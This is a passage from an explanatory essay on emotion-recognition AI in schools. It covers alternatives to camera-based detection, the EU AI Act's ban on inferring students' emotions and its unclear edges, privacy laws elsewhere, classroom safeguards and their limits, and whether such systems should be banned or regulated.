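The simplest alternative to automatic detection is to ask students. A teacher can end a lesson by having them write down what confused them, as Dancey does in Chicago, and an online tutor can include an "I'm stuck" button. D'Mello and colleagues mention two studies, one with 56 trainee teachers and the other with 35 college students, in which sympathetic computer characters responded to students' own reports rather than to automatically detected emotions.

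Asking students how they feel will miss some of them, because they may hide their feelings or get tired of being asked. But asking can get more specific information than a camera can. The physics tutor looked for students who were right but unsure. A program could find many of these students without recording their voices by asking "How confident are you?" after each answer, and could then explain the point to them.

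Students' work often shows what help they need better than their faces do. If a student frowns at an algebra problem but writes the next line correctly, she probably doesn't need help. If she has changed a minus sign to a plus, the teacher can show her the mistake. A confident student who has misunderstood the method may look content, so an emotion detector would miss a problem that a teacher would find by marking the student's work.

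Software can also infer emotions from activity logs, such as how long students take and how many mistakes they make. WestEd's *An Efficacy Study of the MathSpring Personalized Learning System* describes an online maths tutor that uses performance and behaviour data to detect frustration, anxiety and boredom, then offers support through animated companions. WestEd designed a randomised trial with 64 maths teachers and their classes in Massachusetts, using state test scores to measure learning, which is a much stronger design than comparing semesters. But MathSpring also personalises the maths problems and gives teachers data about their classes, so even a clear gain wouldn't show that detecting emotions helped.

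Detecting emotions from logs of students' work doesn't guarantee that they will learn more. In an experiment with 80 learners that D'Mello and colleagues describe, a maths program inferred emotions from the number of steps students took and the time they spent, then sent motivational messages. Students preferred this version but learned no more with it. Log-based detectors also make mistakes, and a school can store their labels as easily as those from a camera. The main advantage of these detectors is that a teacher can check the underlying evidence, such as three wrong answers in a row, although the label "frustrated" is still a guess about the cause.

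Another option is to support everyone without trying to detect who needs help. Strain and D'Mello asked 93 people to study the US Constitution and Bill of Rights for 45 minutes. They told some participants to imagine that they were checking the document for errors as part of a job application. These participants reported more positive feelings and learned more than those who got no such instructions. They also learned more than a group who checked for errors without imagining the job application, so the imagined purpose seems to have mattered. Strain and D'Mello also found benefits in a second experiment with 138 people.

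An imaginary job application might mean little to a ten-year-old learning fractions, but a teacher could introduce the lesson with a purpose that suits the class. A school could test this by randomly choosing which classes hear the new introduction and comparing all the classes' results on the same quiz, marked by someone who doesn't know which class each student is in.

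## What does the law allow, and what can safeguards fix?

Since 2 February 2025, EU law has banned schools and universities from using AI to infer students' emotions from their faces, voices or movements, except for medical or safety reasons. The United Kingdom, the United States and China rely mainly on privacy laws, many of which cover identifying people rather than inferring their emotions. Where emotion AI is legal, safeguards can stop a wrong label from affecting a student for years, but they can't make a frown a more reliable sign of confusion.

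### What the EU ban covers

The ban is in Article 5(1)(f) of the European Union's *Artificial Intelligence Act* (2024). The European Commission's *Guidelines on prohibited AI practices established by the AI Act*, published two days after the ban took effect, break it into four conditions, all of which must hold:

1. Someone sells the system in the EU, puts it into service for this purpose, or uses it.
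2. The system infers people's emotions.
3. This happens in a workplace or an education institution.
4. The system isn't intended for medical or safety reasons.

Both the company that sells a system and the school that uses it can therefore break the law. "Education institution" includes public and private schools, universities and vocational colleges, with students of any age, online or in person. The term also covers admissions tests.

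Article 5(1)(f) doesn't mention biometric data, but the Commission limits the ban to inferences from it, to match the Act's definition of an emotion recognition system. Under the Commission's guidelines, biometric data includes facial expressions, voice, posture, eye movements, heartbeat and typing rhythm. That includes the data used by nearly all the camera and microphone systems described so far.

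Recital 44, the part of the Act's preamble that explains the ban, gives scientific reasons and a reason based on power. People express emotions differently across cultures and situations, and even the same person varies, according to the summary of the recital in *Prohibited practices*, from Germany's Federal Network Agency (Bundesnetzagentur). The recital also cites the systems' limited reliability and lack of specificity. Barrett and colleagues applied the same two tests to facial expressions, and a footnote in the guidelines refers to their review. The reason based on power is that a student can't easily refuse a school's camera, and a wrong inference could lead the school to treat the student unfairly. Better software would weaken the scientific reasons but wouldn't change the school's power over students.

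### Which uses fall inside the ban

The table sorts some common cases according to the Commission's guidelines.

| What the system does | Inside the ban? | Why |
|---|---|---|
| Records that a student is smiling | No | A smile is a visible expression, not an emotion |
| Concludes from the smile that the student is happy | Yes | It infers an emotion from a face |
| Scores students' interest in a lesson from their faces | Yes | The guidelines give interest and attention as an example |
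| Tracks students' gaze in an online exam to catch cheating | No | It infers no emotion, but adding an anxiety score would bring it inside the ban |
| Infers emotion from the wording of a text | No | Wording isn't biometric data |
| Infers emotion from typing rhythm | Yes | Typing rhythm is biometric data |
| Detects fatigue | No | Fatigue is a physical state |
| Reads emotions in a language app that a student chooses at home | No | No education institution is involved |
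| Reads emotions in the same app when a school requires it | Yes | The school has made it part of a student's education |
| Reads trainee actors' emotions in a role-play | No | This holds only if the results can't affect marks or certificates |

The law therefore distinguishes an expression from a feeling, much as psychologists do. Software could legally report that Leila lowered her eyebrows for ten seconds, but not that she was confused.

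The Act's list of emotions, which includes happiness, anger, shame and amusement, gives only examples, so confusion could be covered even though it isn't listed. The Commission wants a broad reading and considers measuring employees' boredom banned in most cases, so a company would be unwise to argue that boredom and confusion are merely "learning states". Calling the result an attitude doesn't help, because the Commission's guidelines count detecting an "angry attitude" as detecting anger.

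Some products will infer both permitted and prohibited states. The system that Zhao and colleagues tested sorts students into five states, including "tired" and "enjoyment". The label "tired" alone would probably be legal, while "enjoyment" would not, even though the same camera and network produce both. A company could also rename "bored" as "tired" to stay within the law. The software often can't tell such states apart, so a regulator would have trouble proving which one it had detected.

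### The medical and safety exceptions

The exceptions are narrow. According to the European Commission, the one for therapeutic use covers medical devices with a CE mark, which shows that a product meets EU requirements. A system that helps an autistic student understand other people's emotions could qualify, as could one that describes a speaker's expression to a blind student. In both cases, the student receives information about other people instead of being analyzed.

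General wellbeing checks don't qualify. A school can't use emotion AI to look for depression or burnout, or to measure motivation or satisfaction with lessons. This rules out one of the more sympathetic reasons for using the technology, which is to find students who are quietly miserable.

"Safety" means protecting life and health, not property. The guidelines' example is a workplace where dangerous machinery or chemicals could hurt someone who lost concentration. A vocational college might make the same argument about a student at a lathe. The college would have to show that nothing less intrusive would work, limit the monitoring to what was necessary and use the data for nothing else. An instructor standing beside the lathe would often be a less intrusive alternative.

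### What remains unclear

Lawyers disagree about whether the ban covers inferring intentions. The Act defines emotion recognition as identifying or inferring "emotions or intentions", but the ban in Article 5(1)(f) mentions only emotions. The European Commission and the Dutch data protection authority read the ban as covering intentions too, and the law firm Freshfields understands the Commission's guidelines this way. *Red Lines under EU AI Act*, an analysis by the think tank Future of Privacy Forum, suggests that the ban leaves intentions out. The legal commentary *Teaching without emotions* wrongly states that the Article mentions intentions.

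Whether predicting an act counts as emotion recognition matters for software that claims to predict cheating, dropping out or violence from a student's face. The guidelines give one such example, a system that infers that a student is "furious and about to become violent", and classify it as emotion recognition. But inferring the fury would be enough for that classification, so the example doesn't settle how to classify a system that predicts only the act.

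It is also unclear whether the ban covers moods. An emotion is usually a reaction to something, while a mood can last for days without an obvious cause. The Future of Privacy Forum points out that neither the Act nor the guidelines distinguish the two. People might therefore argue over whether a term-long profile that describes a student as "generally low" reports a mood or an emotion. But software would normally build such a profile from momentary emotion scores, and producing each score would probably break the ban anyway.

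The think tank also questions whether the ban covers systems that detect emotions only as a secondary function, such as a meeting transcriber that also rates the speakers' feelings. For exams, the guidelines fairly clearly include gaze tracking that also detects anxiety in the ban. A product whose emotion function a school has switched off is harder to judge. A footnote in the guidelines suggests that the ban may apply to selling a system that can infer emotions, even if the buyer doesn't use it that way. Under that reading, the seller could be liable even if the school never used the function.

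There is also a dispute over what counts as biometric data. The EU's data protection law, the GDPR, reserves the term for data that can confirm who someone is. The European Commission uses the AI Act's definition, which has no such requirement, but under Recital 14 of the Act, the term should be interpreted in the light of the GDPR. The Commission's definition covers posture, but if a court followed the GDPR's, the ban might not apply to software that blurs every face and keeps only body coordinates, like the system Platt and colleagues built.

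Systems that score attention but not emotions are perhaps the most important doubtful case for schools. The guidelines give the example of an "emotion recognition AI system" that infers interest and attention, whereas Germany's Bundesnetzagentur lists any AI system that monitors students' attention. A camera that counts raised heads detects a movement, which is legal. If the dashboard presents the count as "attention", a German regulator could well object, although the university might reply that attention isn't an emotion.

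The European Commission's guidelines on prohibited AI practices can't settle these questions, because they are non-binding and the EU's Court of Justice has the final say on interpretation (European Commission, *Commission publishes the Guidelines on prohibited artificial intelligence (AI) practices*, 2025).

### Penalties, enforcement and the 2026 amendments

A company that breaks any of the Article 5 bans can be fined up to €35 million or 7% of its worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher. For small and medium-sized firms, the limit is whichever is lower, so a start-up with a turnover of €5 million would risk at most €350,000. Werner (2025), in *EU Releases Draft Guidelines on Prohibited AI Practices Under AI Act*, notes that public authorities can be fined too, but each member state decides to what extent, so a state school's risk depends on the country.

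Authorities have been able to impose penalties since 2 August 2025, six months after the ban took effect. The Future of Privacy Forum's *Red Lines under the EU AI Act* reported in early 2026 that no authority had announced any enforcement of the Act's bans. No fine for emotion AI in a classroom appears to have become public since then. The lack of public cases could mean that companies have withdrawn their products or that nobody is checking.

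A regulator has already used older data protection law against a similar system. In 2022, Hungary's data protection authority found that Budapest Bank had broken the GDPR by using AI to analyse emotions in the voices of customers and employees, and ordered it to stop. The authority treated the recordings as ordinary personal data, so it didn't need to decide whether they were biometric. A parent could make the same kind of complaint about a classroom system.

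The EU amended the AI Act in July 2026 through *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744*. *Digital Omnibus on AI*, a guide to the changes, reports that the amendment rolled back nothing already in force. In October, the European Commission's *AI Act* page still listed emotion recognition in education as a banned practice. The amendment also banned AI systems that produce non-consensual sexual images or child sexual abuse material. The Commission's *EU ban on AI ‘nudification' apps starts to apply* announced that these bans took effect on 2 December.

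The amendment did delay the rules for "high-risk" systems, which are legal but must meet requirements such as accuracy, documentation and human oversight. National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026) confirms that the delay covers AI used in education. The deadline moved by 16 months, from August 2026 to December 2027. Emotion recognition that qualifies for the medical or safety exception is also high-risk, so schools could use it before December 2027, when most of the rules meant to control it start to apply.

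Software that avoids the ban by tracking only behaviour may still be high-risk. The European Commission's *Guidelines on the ethical use of artificial intelligence* (2026) explain the rules to teachers. According to Digital Watch's *AI education guidelines updated by European Commission*, they warn that some systems for monitoring behaviour, tracking progress or detecting misconduct in tests may be high-risk. Universities have started to tell their staff about the rules too. Utrecht University's *Prohibited AI* gives VR glasses that detect emotions such as aggression in students as an example of a banned system.

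### The law outside the European Union

Britain's Protection of Freedoms Act 2012 requires schools in England and Wales to get a parent's written consent before using a child's biometric information in an automated recognition system. The child can refuse even if the parents agree, and the school must then offer an alternative. But the Act concerns information meant to establish or check identity. An emotion AI system would therefore need consent if it matched each face to a named student, but might not if it labelled the feelings of unidentified students.

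General data protection law still applies to both. In October 2022, the UK regulator, the Information Commissioner's Office, warned organisations about the risks of emotion analysis. Its deputy commissioner, Stephen Bonner, said the office had yet to see any emotion AI that met the legal requirements. The warning did not ban the technology, so a school could still try to show that its own system complied.

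The main US federal law on school records, the Family Educational Rights and Privacy Act of 1974 (FERPA), gives parents, and students once they turn 18, the right to inspect the student's school records. They can ask the school to correct a record that is inaccurate or misleading. If the school refuses, they can have a hearing, and if they lose, they can add a statement to the record. An emotion profile stored under a student's name would probably count as such a record, but a live alert that nobody saved probably wouldn't.

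State laws add other limits. New York's education commissioner banned facial recognition in the state's schools in September 2023, but the law behind the order defines the technology by its ability to identify people, so the ban may not cover systems that only infer feelings. Illinois's Biometric Information Privacy Act of 2008 requires companies to get written consent before scanning the geometry of someone's face. It exempts government bodies and contractors working for them, so private school pupils may have more protection than public school pupils.

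China's Personal Information Protection Law, in force since November 2021, treats biometric data and all data about children under 14 as sensitive. An organisation that relies on consent must ask for it separately, and must ask a parent or guardian if the child is under 14. National rules on facial recognition followed in June 2025, and they too define the technology as a way of identifying people. A system can score posture or expression without identifying anyone, so under that definition Nanjing University's promise not to recognise faces "without authorisation" is less reassuring than it may sound.

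In Hong Kong, where schools have used 4 Little Trees, the Personal Data (Privacy) Ordinance doesn't put biometric data in a special category. A school must tell people why it is collecting their data, collect no more than it needs and let them ask for corrections, but it usually doesn't need their consent to collect the data. The privacy commissioner or a court would have to decide whether a record of every child's expressions is more than a school needs.

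### Which safeguard fixes which error

Schools outside the EU, and schools inside it that use an exempt or borderline system, can still reduce the harm with safeguards, each of which addresses a different error.

| Safeguard | What it can reduce | What it leaves |
|---|---|---|
| Testing in the school's own classrooms | Errors from adult training data, poor light or unusual camera angles | Doubt about whether the test labels are right |
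| Reporting uncertainty | Overconfidence in borderline scores | Errors the software makes confidently |
| Class-level totals | Labels attached to named students | Errors that affect the whole class |
| Short retention | False profiles that reach next year's teacher | Mistakes made during the lesson |
| Consent | Monitoring of students who object | Pressure to agree |
| A right to contest | False entries the student knows about | Errors nobody notices |
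| No use in grades or discipline | Penalties for a false label, and some of the incentive to perform | Effects on the teacher's opinion |

Local testing is hard because the states that schools care about are rare. To estimate a detector's recall to within about 10 percentage points, a school needs roughly 96 real cases (1.96² × 0.5 × 0.5 / 0.1²). If students are confused in 5% of moments, someone would have to label about 1,900 moments to find 96 cases. At the 1.4% rate that Zhao and colleagues recorded, they would have to label nearly 6,900. Separate estimates for boys and girls would require about twice as many, and more still because moments from the same student resemble each other. A primary school with one IT technician could not do this much labelling, though a company or a university could.

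A good test would use students' own accounts as well as observers' labels, and would report precision when each emotion is as common as it is in an ordinary lesson. If the test showed a gap between groups, the developer could try retraining the software, then test it again on new students.

Showing uncertainty would help with Leila's score of 0.58. A dashboard could display "possibly confused" or nothing at all, and Platt and colleagues' "unknown" label is a sensible example to follow. But a dashboard can't flag errors that the software doesn't detect, such as the fixed offset from a student's low brow. Abstaining can also be unfair if the system does it more often for students in dim corners, because the students by the window will then get whatever help it offers.

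Class-level figures cancel some individual errors. Suppose each student's score has a fixed error, and these errors average zero but vary with a standard deviation of 0.10. In the average for 25 students, the typical error shrinks to 0.10 / √25, or 0.02. But if poor lighting raises every student's score by 0.10, the average is also 0.10 too high. Class-level figures can also expose individuals in a small group. A teacher with four students who sees "25% frustrated" may easily guess which student that is.

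Reporting only a combined score for a class doesn't necessarily make a system legal in the EU. The European Commission accepts that measuring a crowd's general noise and mood doesn't infer any one person's emotions, but says a system that looks for many angry faces may. It explains that the ban normally doesn't cover such crowd systems because they aren't used in schools or workplaces. The Hanoi system that Nguyen and colleagues tested classifies individual faces before combining the results into a class score, so an EU school would have difficulty defending it.

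Deleting labels quickly is probably the most effective single measure against false profiles. If the school deletes every label when the lesson ends, a new teacher in September can't be misled by old ones. But this conflicts with the right to contest, because a student can't challenge a label that no longer exists, and an auditor can't check it. One compromise would be to delete individual students' labels immediately and keep a small, separate test set from volunteers.

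Consent gives weak protection in a school. In 2019, Sweden's data protection authority fined the municipality of Skellefteå 200,000 kronor after a school used facial recognition to take attendance in a class of 22 students. The families had agreed, but the authority ruled that their consent wasn't valid because students depend on the school. A classroom camera also films everyone, so one student's refusal has little effect unless the system can exclude that student, which may require recognising them first. The EU ban applies even with consent, which isn't one of its exceptions.

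A right to contest labels works only if students know what the school has recorded. The school should ask students how they felt before showing them the labels. It would also need a rule for disagreements. Nobody can independently prove what Leila felt, so requiring her to prove the software wrong would make the right almost useless. Removing a label whenever the student disputes it would be fairer, even though some accurate labels would be lost.

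Keeping labels out of grades and discipline would remove the most obvious penalties for being misread and give students less reason to perform for a measure such as the heads-up rate. But a teacher who has read that a boy is "often disengaged" can't easily forget it when deciding whom to call on.

### Keeping observations apart from claims

*Signals Are Not States* (Bagheri Nezhad, 2026) proposes building several of these safeguards into the software. Its framework, NSCR, separates three kinds of statement: observations, such as that a student didn't speak during a discussion; hypotheses, such as that the student is confused; and stereotype-risk claims, such as that the student is lazy or weak at the language. The system can report an observation and withhold the other two.

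The software works in four stages. Detectors first pick out events such as a hand going up or a question from the teacher. The software then stores each event as a fact, with its time, the detector it came from, the detector's confidence and the kind of classroom in which a rule about that fact should apply. Next, it uses explicit rules to combine the facts into a hypothesis. Finally, a layer of policies determines whether the software reports the hypothesis, withholds it or sends it to a person.

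For instance, before the system can report that a quiet student isn't participating, it has to establish that the student had a chance to speak. It checks that the activity called for individual answers, that other students weren't talking over each other, and that speaking up is a reasonable sign of engagement in that classroom. If any of these checks fails, it can report only that it detected no speaking turn.

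The support for a hypothesis is a weighted average of the confidence in its facts, minus penalties for broken rules and for matching a known stereotype without the context that would justify it. In an example with invented values, the software assigns 95% confidence to the fact that Leila was silent and 75% to the fact that she looked away from the screen. With equal weights, the average is 0.85. The claim that she is disengaged matches a known stereotype that silence means disengagement, so if nothing shows that she had a chance to speak, the penalty might be 0.50. Support falls to 0.35, and with a threshold of 0.70 the system withholds the claim. If her teacher had just asked her a question, the penalty might be only 0.05, and support would be 0.80. The claim would then also need more support than the next-best explanation, by a set margin, and a stereotype risk within a separate limit.

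The example also shows a weakness, because the 0.85 measures only how sure the software is that Leila was silent and looked away, not how often students who do this are disengaged. Inferring disengagement from behavior is the same reverse inference that causes so much trouble with faces. If she didn't answer because she was working out the algebra, the system could still call her disengaged with a support of 0.80, which a teacher might easily mistake for a probability.

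Bagheri Nezhad hasn't shown that NSCR works in a classroom. The paper describes its contribution as methodological and proposes tests instead of reporting results. One test would measure the share of the system's claims that lack enough evidence. Another would measure how much cultural groups differ in how well the software's confidence matches its accuracy. A system could score well on the first test by rarely making claims, so the paper also recommends reporting how often the system answers. Someone would still have to write rules for each kind of classroom with local teachers and families, which would cost a lot.

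In the EU, whether NSCR was legal would depend on which level it reported. "No speaking turn observed" should be legal, but "confusion candidate" probably wouldn't be if the system inferred it from gaze or voice. Adding "candidate" makes the claim more honest, but the software is still inferring a feeling from biometric data.

### Problems that no safeguard removes

Safeguards can't provide a correct answer to test these systems against. A school may have good reasons to prefer students' reports to observers' labels, but no test will show whether a particular student reported a feeling accurately.

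Safeguards also can't keep students from noticing the camera that films them. Even software that deleted its labels within seconds would have to scan every face during the lesson, and students would have to trust the school's claim that the labels had been deleted. Bagheri Nezhad acknowledges that no design of this kind removes the risk of surveillance, and that a stored list of events can still reveal sensitive information about a child.

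Safeguards also do not control what happens after a change of management. A school that installs cameras to measure the mood of a whole class already has most of the equipment it needs to profile individual students. The next head teacher may see profiling as a cheap way to improve discipline. A contract can forbid this, but the ban only works if somebody reads and enforces it.

### Should schools ban emotion AI or regulate it?

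The European Data Protection Board and the European Data Protection Supervisor called for a general ban on inferring emotions with AI while legislators were negotiating the AI Act. According to the Future of Privacy Forum, they described the practice as "highly undesirable" and wanted exceptions only for well-specified uses such as health or research. The final Act bans it only in workplaces and education and treats most other uses as high-risk.

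A ban has practical advantages over regulation, which would require thousands of schools to judge error rates, base rates and vendors' test methods. Even researchers sometimes get these wrong. A ban also protects students who are in no position to refuse. Students would probably lose little, since experiments haven't shown that detecting their emotions makes the help they then receive much more effective.

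One argument for regulating emotion AI instead of banning it is that it could help students whom teachers miss. A shy student may never press the "I'm stuck" button, and a ban does nothing to help that student. The ban also treats similar uses differently. A ten-year-old may use an emotion-reading language app at home without any of the school's safeguards, but the school may not assign the same app as homework. The ban doesn't cover software that guesses a student's mood from the wording of an essay, although a false "depressed" label from that software could do as much harm in a school record as one from a camera.

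That last objection is a good reason to extend protection to stored labels from any source, but a weak reason to allow cameras. The risk to research is more serious, since a ban could prevent anyone from finding out whether better systems work. The Act leaves some room for research because it doesn't apply to AI systems developed and used solely for that purpose in science. Data protection and research ethics rules still apply, so a university could run a trial with volunteers but couldn't quietly enrol a whole school.

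The disagreement is partly about evidence and partly about values. If a large randomised trial showed that detection itself helped students learn, including the groups that software tends to misread, the scientific case for a complete ban would be much weaker. The argument about power would still apply. Some parents would accept a camera that reliably detected when their child was confused, while others would object to it more the better it got at reading their child's face.

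On present evidence, the EU's ban on individual emotion scores in ordinary lessons is the better policy, because the benefit is unproven and students can't easily refuse. A country that prefers regulation to a ban could get much of the same protection by requiring independent tests before a sale, banning stored emotion profiles and putting the burden of proof on the vendor, though few vendors could meet that standard today.
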